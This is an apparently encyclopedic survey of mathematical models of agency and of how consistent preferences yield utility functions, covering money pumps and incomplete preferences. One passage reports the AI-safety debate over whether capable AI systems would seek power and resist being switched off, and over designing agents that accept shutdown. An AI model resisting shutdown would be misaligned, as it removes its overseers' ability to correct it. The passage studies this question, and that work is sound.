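# Mathematical models of goal-directed agency and of agents' goals

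## What an agent is and what a mathematical model of one must contain

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings, takes actions that affect them, and behaves in a way that one can describe as pursuing a goal. People and animals are the usual examples, and computer scientists now also use the word for AI systems that browse the web or write and run code for a user. Economics, control theory, artificial intelligence, biology and philosophy have each produced accounts of agents, several of them mathematical. The mathematical accounts represent the goal as a formal object, such as a number assigned to each possible outcome, and include theorems about whatever pursues it. Such a theory also needs a way to distinguish agents from everything else, which is surprisingly hard.

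Most people would say that a falling stone is not an agent and that a chess program is at least something like one, but they disagree about a thermostat. Gravity and air resistance fix the stone's path, and supposing that the stone prefers the ground does not help anyone predict it. The chess program searches through possible continuations and picks a move, and its opponent does well to assume that it is trying to win. The thermostat reads the temperature of a room, switches a heater on when the reading drops below a set point and switches it off when the reading rises above it. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer and the room stays roughly as warm as before.

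### Four conditions for agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) reviewed the definitions then current in robotics and AI and found many of them incomplete, because they relied on words like "perception", "action" and "goal" that need defining just as much. The definitions shared the idea of a system that acts by itself, in some environment, in line with a goal or norm. The paper drew three conditions from this idea. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) later split the last condition in two, giving four.

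The system must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, and it must help maintain that boundary. Gas in a tank does not meet this requirement, because the tank alone holds the gas together.

An agent must also be the source of its own actions, which is hard to define. Barandiaran and colleagues use a condition weaker than causation. They require that at certain times an agent, unlike a stone, modulates its interaction with the environment, meaning that it changes the conditions under which the two affect each other. Supplying the energy is a poor criterion because a gliding bird steers while the wind does nearly all the work. Statistical influence from the system to its environment is also a poor criterion because it doesn't separate a person diving into the sea from a person falling off the same cliff, whose descents follow almost the same physics. The diver differs by having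 modulated the interaction with a few muscle movements at the edge.

The third condition is a goal or norm, a standard by which the behaviour can succeed or fail. A planet's motion has no such standard, because the planet cannot fail to obey gravity. The tremors of Parkinson's disease meet the first two conditions, since they start in the patient's own body, but they answer to no norm of the patient's and nobody counts them as actions. The fourth condition is adaptation, which means that the system adjusts what it does in response to what it takes in, so as to serve the goal. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten gets what its body needs, but it is not the agent because its mother does the regulating. A bacterium that swims towards its food meets all four conditions.

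The thermostat and the chess program are harder to classify, because it depends on where a goal has to come from. Barandiaran and colleagues require it to come from the system itself. The bacterium must find food to continue existing, and this gives it a norm that no observer had to supply. The two machines don't qualify, because they only optimise a function that somebody else fixed. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran still holds that agents bring a distinct kind of causation into the world, in which goals take the place of equilibria. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) sets a much looser test, under which a system can be an agent while pursuing objectives that its user specified, as long as it chooses its actions as it goes along. This test excludes a robot that follows a preset path.

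*A Matter of Time* (2026) points out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all keep up a stable or recurring pattern of behaviour. A loose definition, under which any state that an observer can pick out as "preferred" counts as a goal, does not distinguish between them. But the strict definition would exclude most of the mathematics, because the models in economics and machine learning describe maximising a given function and generally allow the goal to come from any source.

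### The agent-environment loop

They also tend to start after somebody has drawn the boundary. On one side is the agent, on the other the environment, and the two take turns sending each other signals. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set this out in a form that needs very little notation. At step $t$ the environment sends an observation $o_t$ and the agent replies with an action $a_t$. The history

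$$h_t = o_1 a_1 o_2 a_2 \dots a_{t-1} o_t$$

is everything that has passed between them up to the agent's next move. A policy $\pi(a \mid h)$ gives the probability of each next action after each history. The environment is the same sort of object facing the other way: $\mu(o \mid h, a)$ gives the probability of each next observation, given the history and the latest action. (Legg and Hutter also attach a reward, a number saying how well things are going, to each observation.)

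This description is very broad. In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) give the example of an agent at a computer terminal connected to the web, whose actions are keystrokes and mouse movements and whose observations are the pixels on the screen. The same definitions apply to agents built on large language models. In the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), the model's parameters serve as the policy and the actions are mostly pieces of text.

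Much of the theory adds a restriction on the environment. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the current state of the environment, and the next state depends only on that state and the agent's action. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the state is hidden, and the agent gets only an observation that carries some information about it.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with a game. The player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up, the environment tosses two coins, and the player wins a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins, a guess of 1 wins half the time and a guess of 0 or 2 wins a quarter of the time, so a good policy is to guess 1 after every history. If the coins might be biased, a better policy is to count the heads and change the guess when the count suggests a strong enough bias. If each coin lands heads with probability $p$, two heads are more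 likely than one when $p^2 > 2p(1-p)$, which simplifies to $p > 2/3$.

Nothing so far constrains what happens inside the player. Legg and Hutter allow $\pi$ to be an algorithm that prints the digits of $\sqrt{e}$, or a person pressing buttons. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto, Van Roy and colleagues, 2023) treats "agent" and "policy" as the same thing, and requires only at least two possible actions and at least one possible observation. On that definition, the thermostat is a policy that depends only on the latest reading, and the stone is a policy too if its two actions are listed as "fall" and "stay put". The notion of a policy is therefore too broad to capture agency, if agency involves a goal.

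To bring the goal in, and what the agent takes to be true, the standard model adds three ingredients. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, sets them out for a POMDP with hidden state $z$. The world-model is a pair: $p(o \mid z)$ says which observations each state tends to produce, and $T(z' \mid z, a)$ says how actions change the state. The belief $q_t(z)$ is a probability distribution over what the hidden state might be at step $t$. The agent updates it by first pushing the old belief through the transition rule and then correcting it with the new observation by Bayes's rule:

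$$\bar q_t(z) = \sum_{z'} T(z \mid z', a_{t-1})\, q_{t-1}(z'), \qquad q_t(z) \propto p(o_t \mid z)\, \bar q_t(z).$$

The utility function $u(\tau)$ assigns a number to each complete course of events $\tau$, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. An ideal agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility, calculated using the world-model's probabilities.

In the coin game, the hidden state is the kind of coins in play, and utility is money won. Suppose the player starts out 90% sure that the coins are fair and sees a 10% chance that they are biased to land heads nine times in ten. At first the best guess is one head. After two heads come up, the player's belief that the coins are biased rises to about 26%, but one head is still the better guess, with a 42% chance of winning against 40% for two heads. After two heads come up again, that belief reaches 54%, and the player should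 switch to guessing two heads, which has a 55% chance of winning against 33% for one head.

Anyone watching the game can write down the agent's observations and actions, but they can't see its world-model, its utility, or a belief changing from 10% to 26%. A program that looked up its guess for every possible history in a long table would play identically, yet it might contain nothing that resembles a probability or a preference. The same beliefs can also serve opposite goals, and an agent with a harmless goal can still do harm if its beliefs are false. Levine's example is a drone that could deliver a pizza or a bomb, and that will set the pizza down in traffic if its map mislabels a highway as the address.

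### Dennett's three stances

One response is to ask what method predicts the machine's behavior, rather than what is inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took this approach, and many later definitions of agency are attempts to make his idea precise. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) distinguishes three such methods, which Dennett calls stances, and illustrates them with a chess-playing computer.

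From the physical stance, one predicts a system's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. This works in principle for a chess computer, though tracing every current through its circuits would be impractical, and it is the only stance from which one can predict a breakdown. From the design stance, one ignores the physics and assumes that the system will do what it was designed to do. For example, one can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The opponent of a good chess computer usually cannot use either stance and instead takes the intentional stance, working out which move would be best, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expecting the computer to make it.

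In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the intentional stance as a procedure for predicting behavior. The predictor decides to treat the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants based on those beliefs. The predictions are often coarse. A chess player with dozens of legal moves has perhaps half a dozen worth considering, and the intentional stance may not narrow the prediction any further, but ruling out the other moves still provides a great deal of information.

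An obvious objection is that the recipe seems to work on anything. Dennett raises it himself with the example of the lectern in his lecture room, which one can describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. He replies that this description adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The same reply applies to the stone. Attributing beliefs and desires to the chess computer does help, because without them its opponent has no practical way to predict its moves.

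A thermostat is an intermediate case. Describing what it "wants" predicts when the heater will come on, but an engineer who understands the mechanism doesn't need that description. Dennett also notes that little ties the device to temperature. If the same mechanism is connected to a water tank, its "belief" that the room is cold becomes a belief about the water level. As it gains eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it could be installed in fewer other places and still work. Dennett treats this as a matter of degree, and so does Levine, who puts a thermostat, a chess engine and a human being on one scale and asks what increases along it.

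It is less clear whether all this makes agency a matter of opinion. In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. By 1981 he wanted to discourage the more radical reading. He argued that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can compute every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. They miss a real pattern if they do not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

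The recipe leaves many details open, including how much better the predictions must be, which rival method they are compared with, and how rational the system has to be. Formal versions of the intentional stance are largely ways of specifying these details.

### Three questions about agency and mathematics

People who ask whether agency is a mathematical property may be asking any of three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

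The question may be whether agency can be formally defined at all. Barandiaran and colleagues describe complete success as a definition that could be applied almost automatically to a simulation with unlabelled variables. It would separate system from environment, identify the norms and determine whether the system is an agent. The relevant evidence would be an actual definition and a check that it classifies the clear cases correctly. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) gets part of the way. It uses simple artificial universes that follow the same laws more or less everywhere, so nothing in the rules marks out an agent in advance. It defines an entity as a pattern across space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable, then defines action and perception for such entities. Soap bubbles also fit this idea of an entity, so agents need further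 criteria, and the pursuit of goals is the one element Biehl leaves undefined.

Machine learning has a milder form of the same gap. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) observe that their field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP and its relatives, but no standard model of an agent. A reply, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), treats this gap as the root of the other problems the first paper raises. It may also be too much to demand an exact definition of agency. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) thought that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that it is a mistake to insist on a definition that settles whether they apply in every conceivable state of the world.

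Even with a good definition of an agent, the mathematical facts about a system's inputs and outputs may not be enough to apply it. It may also require choices by an observer or facts about the system's insides. A formal definition can refer to an observer. Velocity, for example, is defined exactly but relative to a frame of reference, and Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that agency is relative in a similar way. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that judging agency requires examining how the system is organised. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone is a poor guide, partly because a brain does not lose its capacity for agency when the body cannot carry out what it intends. Theorems about what behaviour determines bear on this question. They could show that inputs and outputs cannot distinguish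 two goals, because both produce the same policy in every environment, or that only one goal fits the behaviour, at least under the theorem's assumptions.

Research on agency uses both proof and experiment. A theorem establishes what follows if a system meets certain conditions, and measurement is needed to find out whether a given animal or program meets them. Some measurements can be made without first defining a goal. Levine cites the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a system still succeeds about half the time. It had reached about sixteen hours by May 2026. Other work relies on neither proof nor experiment. Abel, Barreto and colleagues describe their case for frame-dependence as purely philosophical for now, and Barandiaran and colleagues offer their definition as a proposal that they may have to revise in light of later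 models and experiments.

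## How consistent preferences yield a utility function

An ideal agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, but we can't directly observe the utility a person or company assigns to each outcome. It is often easier to find out which of two options an agent prefers. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Decision theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem and have since proved several others.

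### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The theorem starts from a finite set $\Omega$ of outcomes. A lottery $L$ gives each outcome $\omega$ a probability $L(\omega)$, and a single outcome counts as the lottery that gives it probability 1. The notation $L \succeq M$ means that the agent likes $L$ at least as much as $M$. The agent is indifferent between them ($L \sim M$) if both $L \succeq M$ and $M \succeq L$ hold, and strictly prefers $L$ ($L \succ M$) if only the first holds. The mixture $pL + (1-p)N$ is the lottery that leads to $L$ with probability $p$ and to $N$ otherwise.

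The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the four axioms in this form, for all lotteries $L$, $M$ and $N$:

- Completeness: $L \succeq M$ or $M \succeq L$.
- Transitivity: if $L \succeq M$ and $M \succeq N$, then $L \succeq N$.
- Independence: if $L \succ M$, then $pL + (1-p)N \succ pM + (1-p)N$ whenever $0 < p < 1$.
- Continuity: if $L \succ M \succ N$, there are probabilities $p$ and $q$ strictly between 0 and 1 such that $pL + (1-p)N \succ M \succ qL + (1-q)N$.

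Completeness requires the agent, given any two lotteries, to prefer one or be indifferent between them. Independence requires the agent to keep its preference between two lotteries when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of someone who violates continuity by preferring two candy bars to one but refusing any risk of sudden death to get the second bar.

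An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u: \Omega \to \mathbb{R}$ such that

$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \ge \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega).$$

The proof constructs $u$ from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent's favourite outcome is a week by the sea ($A$), its least favourite is a week at home ($C$), and a week in the mountains ($B$) comes between them. We set $u(A) = 1$ and $u(C) = 0$, then offer the agent a choice between $B$ for certain and a lottery that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. By continuity, the agent prefers the lottery when $p$ is high enough and prefers $B$ when $p$ is low enough. Independence implies that a higher $p$ is always better, so its preference switches at a single value of $p$. The agent can't strictly prefer the lottery at that value, because by continuity it would then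 also prefer a lottery with a slightly lower $p$, and below the switch it prefers $B$. A similar argument rules out a strict preference for $B$, so by completeness the agent must be indifferent. We set $u(B)$ to this value of $p$, so if the switch comes at 70%, then $u(B) = 0.7$.

It remains to show that the agent ranks lotteries by the average of these numbers, and this is where independence matters most. Let $D$ be a week of camping, which the agent likes exactly as much as a 20% chance of the sea and an 80% chance of staying at home, so that $u(D) = 0.2$. Now consider a coin toss between the mountains and camping. Given independence and the other axioms, the agent doesn't mind if someone replaces a prize with another that it likes equally well, whatever else the lottery contains. Replacing both prizes gives

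$$\tfrac12 B + \tfrac12 D \;\sim\; \tfrac12(0.7A + 0.3C) + \tfrac12(0.2A + 0.8C) \;=\; 0.45A + 0.55C.$$

The coin toss is worth the same to the agent as a 45% chance of the sea, and 0.45 is the average of 0.7 and 0.2. The same replacement turns any lottery into one that gives $A$ with some probability and $C$ otherwise, and that probability equals the original lottery's expected utility. Since the agent always prefers a higher chance of $A$, it prefers a higher expected utility. Without independence, the value of a prize could depend on which other prizes were in the lottery, and a weighted sum would no longer represent the agent's preferences.

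The choice of 1 and 0 for the ends of the scale was arbitrary. If we had chosen 100 and 20 instead, the mountains would have had a utility of 76, and the ranking of lotteries would have been the same. In general, we can replace $u$ by $au + b$ for any $a > 0$, and no other change preserves the representation. The zero and unit of a temperature scale are arbitrary in the same way. It makes sense to say that the mountains lie 70% of the way from home to the sea, but not that the sea is twice as good as the mountains, or that one agent's utility is greater than another's.

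The theorem applies equally to an agent that chooses by habit, as long as its choices are consistent, so it does not imply that the agent calculates anything. The utility function is also derived from the preferences, so it would be circular to explain why someone prefers the sea by pointing to its higher utility.

### Deriving probabilities as well

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as known, which suits dice and roulette wheels. Most choices are not like that. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to derive the probabilities from preferences too. In Savage's framework an agent chooses between acts, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If someone would rather receive \$100 in the event of rain than \$100 in the event that the home team wins, Savage counts that person as thinking rain more likely. Savage's axioms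 again include completeness and transitivity. The counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle, under which a preference between two acts does not depend on the states in which they lead to the same outcome. Another axiom requires states fine-grained enough to divide the world into events as improbable as one likes. From these axioms Savage obtained exactly one probability function $P$, together with a utility function $u$ that is unique up to scale and shift, such that the agent ranks acts by

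$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)),$$

where $f(s)$ is the outcome of act $f$ in state $s$ (with an integral in place of the sum when there are infinitely many states).

This formula uses the same probabilities for every act, so it can rank acts wrongly if they affect the state. Suppose a student is deciding whether to study for an exam, and the states are "pass" and "fail". In either state, the student is better off without having done a week of work, so the formula ranks not studying higher, whatever the probabilities. It ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. Someone using Savage's theory therefore has to choose states that studying cannot influence, such as which questions will come up.

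The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker removed this restriction in the 1960s. In their theory the agent has preferences between propositions, meaning anything that might be true, including "I study" and "I pass". The desirability $V$ of a proposition is an average over the ways in which it could come true, weighted by how likely each would be if it did:

$$V(\text{study}) = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{study})\,V(\text{study and pass}) + P(\text{fail} \mid \text{study})\,V(\text{study and fail}).$$

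If passing adds 10, the work of studying subtracts 1, and studying raises the chance of passing from 40% to 90%, then studying scores 8 and not studying scores 4.

The drawback is that preferences no longer determine the agent's beliefs. If the desirability of a certain truth is set to zero, then for a suitable constant $c$, replacing $P$ with $P(1 + cV)$ and $V$ with $V/(1 + cV)$ leaves the ranking of all propositions unchanged. For example, with $c = 0.5$, an agent that gives rain probability 50% and desirability −1, and dry weather desirability +1, has the same preferences as an agent that gives rain probability 25% and desirability −2, and dry weather desirability 2/3. The ambiguity disappears only if desirability is unbounded in both directions, because then $1 + cV$ would be negative somewhere for every nonzero $c$.

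### Money pumps

None of these theorems gives a reason to obey the axioms. The usual reason is that an agent who violates them will give away something for nothing. Gustafsson illustrates this with what philosophers call a money pump. A professor in 1955 holds contract A, a full professorship at \$5,000 a year. Contract B is an associate professorship at \$5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at \$6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige outweighs a small loss of pay, but prefers C to A because the difference in pay is large. The professor therefore pays the dean \$20 to swap A for C, another \$20 to swap C for B, and another \$20 to swap B for A. The professor now has contract A again, is \$60 poorer, and is still willing to pay for C.

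A professor who knew the dean's plan could avoid the trap by reasoning backwards. Accepting B would lead to paying again for A, so after the first swap the professor is choosing between keeping C for a total of \$20 and ending up with A for a total of \$60. The professor prefers C and stops there. Paying \$20 for a contract that the professor prefers to the original does not show that the professor is irrational.

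Gustafsson therefore gives another version, which works against people who plan ahead. The dean first offers to end the meeting for \$20, with the professor keeping A. If the professor refuses, the dean offers B in exchange for A, and accepting ends the trading. If the professor refuses again, the dean offers C in exchange for A and then stops. The professor would accept that last offer, and so would accept B at the second offer to avoid ending up with C. The opening offer is then a choice between keeping A for \$20 and getting B for free. If the professor prefers A to B by more than \$20, it makes sense to pay. But the professor could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

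The pump shows that strict preferences should not run in a circle, but transitivity requires more than this. Suppose someone cannot taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, but can tell three from one and prefers three. If taste is all that matters, this person is indifferent between one and two and between two and three, which violates transitivity without any circle of strict preferences. Gustafsson solves this by adding small costs. If a cent is enough to break a tie, the person prefers one lump for free to two lumps for one cent, two lumps for one cent to three lumps for two cents, and three lumps for two cents to one lump for free. These strict preferences run in a circle, so the pump works again. If a cent is not enough to break the tie, it is doubtful that the person was indifferent, and the argument then depends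 on completeness.

Levine suggests that exploitation could also explain why agents would come to resemble utility maximisers. Agents that pay to trade in a circle end up poorer, so over time competition may select for agents that are well described as maximising something, whether or not anyone designed them that way. This claim is about what tends to happen, and it requires that exploiters exist. Gustafsson argues only that preferences are irrational if there is a possible situation in which they would lead the agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. However, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) prove in *On money pumps* that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps, without missing any opportunities for gain in their sense.

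### Whether an agent must be able to compare everything

Completeness is a substantive requirement, because an agent can pick one of two options without having compared them. Thornley imagines someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. They have no preference either way, and adding a dollar to the egg does not change this. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical piles of banknotes would make them prefer that pile. Decision theorists say that this person has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, which violates completeness.

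Robert Aumann, who helped develop the modern theory, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms (quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, 2026). He thought all the axioms were inaccurate as descriptions of real life, but found this one hard to accept even as an ideal. Without completeness, the agent still has a goal, but it is represented by a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent prefers one option to another when all the functions rank it higher. Some functions might rank the egg above the album and others the album above the egg, but all rank the egg with a dollar above the egg alone. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, works out what form such a set takes when the probabilities are subjective as well.

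A trader could exploit an agent like this, but the agent can avoid it. Suppose the agent owns the egg, and the trader offers to swap it for the album, then to swap it back for the album and a dollar. The agent has no preference against either swap, and if it accepts both, it loses a dollar. But it can stop after the first swap and keep the album, which it does not consider worse than the egg.

Writers on AI safety had long held that this sort of loss was unavoidable. They cited "coherence theorems" which, in their view, showed that any agent not describable as an expected-utility maximiser would follow some strategy that was worse than another available to it. They inferred that sufficiently advanced AI systems would be expected-utility maximisers, and would probably seek power and resist being switched off. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that none of them had this conclusion.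 The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey do not mention exploitation. The "Dutch book" arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it connects undominated policies with the maximisation of expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

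Thornley also proposed that agents with preferential gaps follow a rule of never choosing something strictly worse than an option they have already turned down. An agent that has swapped the egg for the album will then refuse to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. The rule never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards. Such an agent moves on to a later choice only if at least one option there is no worse than anything it is giving up. Suppose the rule then made it take X over Y, even though it strictly preferred Y. Y would have to be worse than something it had turned down, and by transitivity X would be too. The agent could therefore end up with X only if the later choice contained no acceptable option, and it would not have moved on to such a choice.

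The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that a theorem about money pumps is easy to prove. Suppose a function gives the amount that an agent would pay to move from any state of the world to any other. If no cycle of moves makes the agent pay a positive total, then an agent that would pay to go from $w_1$ to $w_2$ and from $w_2$ to $w_3$ must demand compensation to go from $w_3$ back to $w_1$. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it only rules out cycles. As Shah acknowledged, it assumes completeness, because it gives the agent a price for every move. By the end they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether other writers had made a serious mistake by leaving out the assumption.

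*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. Thornley answered that the paper considered only one way of making decisions, in which the agent judges each trade separately and refuses if any of its utility functions ranks the new option lower. Such an agent would refuse to swap the egg for the album, even if it knew that it could then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. It misses a free dollar because it doesn't look ahead.

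*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) formalizes Thornley's idea as a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable given its current preferences and picks one that no other acceptable plan strictly beat at an earlier point. Petersen assumes only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, an assumption weaker than transitivity. He proves that an agent following the rule is never forced into a sure loss and never ends up with one by choosing arbitrarily. The results cover agents that reconsider their plans at every step and agents that reason backwards from the end, and they extend to decisions under uncertainty.

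Petersen then asks whether such an agent gradually comes to behave as if its preferences were complete, since each option it turns down restricts what it may choose later. Petersen argues that this doesn't happen when the agent can foresee the possible choices, because it picked among whole plans at the start, when all the acceptable ones were open to it. When it encounters choices it never conceived of, some narrowing is possible, but only up to a limit that depends on the number of incomparable options. In a discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that once the agent has chosen a plan, it acts just like an agent with complete preferences. This matters for Thornley's proposal to build AI systems that have no preference about when they are shut down, because an agent that has chosen a plan might defend it. Petersen agreed that the rule would not be enough to make an agent safe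 to shut down, but denied that it made preferences complete. Offered the egg, the egg plus a dollar, or the album, the agent might take the album today and the egg plus a dollar tomorrow. A utility function could explain this only by ranking those two equally, but then the agent would always have to prefer the album to the plain egg, and it does not.

Gustafsson had considered rules of this kind before Thornley and Petersen proposed theirs, and had rejected them. His own argument for completeness uses a series of offers to the owner of the egg:

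1. Pay \$1 and keep the egg.
2. If not, pay \$2 and keep the egg.
3. If not, swap the egg for the album.
4. If not, either keep the egg for free or swap it for the album minus \$1.

Accepting any offer ends the series. At the last offer, the owner might choose either option, since neither is better. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks ending with the album minus \$1, which is worse than the album, and cannot lead to anything the owner prefers to the album. So a cautious owner accepts offer 3. This makes offer 2 a choice between the egg minus \$2 and the album, and again the owner might choose either. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks losing \$2 and cannot lead to anything the owner prefers to losing \$1, so the cautious owner pays the dollar, even though refusing every offer would have cost nothing.

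An owner who followed Thornley's rule would not need this caution. After turning down the album, they would not accept the album minus \$1, so they could refuse every offer and keep the egg. Gustafsson objects that the album at its full value is no longer available by the last offer, and that a rational agent should consider only the options still open. The disagreement is therefore about whether options an agent has turned down may influence its choices when it has no preference between those that remain.

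*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees with Thornley and Petersen, and reports that many decision theorists do not regard completeness as a requirement of rationality. They require only that one could fill in the missing preferences without creating an inconsistency. An agent could easily remember what it has turned down, and no trader could then exploit its preferential gaps. The threat of exploitation therefore gives little reason to expect that every capable agent will have a single utility function, even if Gustafsson is right that a perfectly rational agent would ignore the past.

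### What people actually choose

Whether a particular creature satisfies the axioms is an empirical question, and the best-known evidence that people do not comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Imagine a draw from 100 tickets, with four lotteries that pay as follows:

| Lottery | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$1 million | \$1 million | \$1 million |
| 2 | \$0 | \$5 million | \$1 million |
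| 3 | \$1 million | \$1 million | \$0 |
| 4 | \$0 | \$5 million | \$0 |

Many people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2, because they would rather have a certain million than run even a 1% risk of getting nothing. They also prefer lottery 4 to lottery 3, because a 10% chance of \$5 million seems better than an 11% chance of \$1 million. No utility function fits both choices. Writing $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ for the utilities of nothing, \$1 million and \$5 million, the first preference requires

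$$u_1 > 0.01\,u_0 + 0.10\,u_5 + 0.89\,u_1, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u_1 > 0.01\,u_0 + 0.10\,u_5,$$

while the second requires

$$0.90\,u_0 + 0.10\,u_5 > 0.11\,u_1 + 0.89\,u_0, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u_1 < 0.01\,u_0 + 0.10\,u_5.$$

The choices violate independence. Lotteries 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on the last 89 tickets, and so do lotteries 3 and 4. On the other tickets, the choice between 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between 3 and 4.

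This does not refute von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose theorem concerns agents that obey the axioms. The theorem also gives no reason to doubt that people choose as Allais described. Gustafsson argues that such people are irrational, because one can pump money out of them too, and this argument does not rely on completeness. Suppose someone holds a coin toss that leads to lottery 3 on heads and lottery 2 on tails. After the toss, a dealer will offer to exchange lottery 3 for lottery 4, or lottery 2 for lottery 1, for \$20, and the person will gladly pay. Before the toss, they can foresee that they will in effect hold a coin toss between lotteries 4 and 1 and be \$20 poorer. But both coin tosses give a 5% chance of \$5 million, a 50% chance of \$1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. So if the dealer offers to go away for \$10, they should accept, and they will have paid \$10 to keep the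 coin toss they already had. They could protect themselves by resolving to refuse every offer, but after the toss they would have to turn down an exchange that they strictly prefer, which the owner of the egg never has to do.

People's choices violate Savage's axioms in a similar way. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win \$100 on red than on black, but would also rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies that it is less probable. Adam Elga and Gustafsson argue in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* (2026) that under very general conditions, anyone who cares in this way about whether the odds are known is open to a money pump.

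Economists can also measure how far a consumer is from consistency, as in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026). In an example from the paper, a consumer spends \$11 on one basket of goods when another would have cost \$8, and later, at different prices, spends \$9 on the other basket when the first would have cost \$7. Each basket seems preferable to the other. A trader who bought each basket at the lower price and sold it to the consumer at the higher one would make \$5, a quarter of the \$20 spent. This kind of measurement tests whether any utility function fits the purchases, assuming that the consumer's tastes stayed the same. It does not test independence, because the purchases involve no lotteries.

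All these tests depend on how the researcher describes the outcomes. If getting nothing after turning down a certain million feels worse than simply getting nothing, one could count them as two outcomes with different utilities, and the Allais choices would then violate no axiom. Gustafsson points out that without limits on such redescription, no sequence of choices could count as inconsistent. He treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a related result, that every system has at least a trivial description in terms of goals and beliefs. To test whether a person or a language model has consistent preferences, a researcher must therefore decide what counts as the same outcome before looking at the choices.

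## Writing a goal as a reward, a utility over histories or a distribution over observations

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and when an agent acts over time, an outcome is a whole history of observations and actions. With ten possible observations and ten possible actions at each step, there are $10^{40}$ possible twenty-step histories, so nobody could list a utility for each. Engineers usually assign numbers to single steps and add them up. Some neuroscientists instead write the goal as a probability distribution over what the agent would like to observe. Both methods are compact, but neither can express every goal.

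### How rewards score a policy

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, a distribution $\mu_0$ over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The reward function assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the discount factor makes later rewards count for less. A course of events $\tau = s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \dots$ has the return

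$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t),$$

and the score of a policy is its expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G(\tau)]$.

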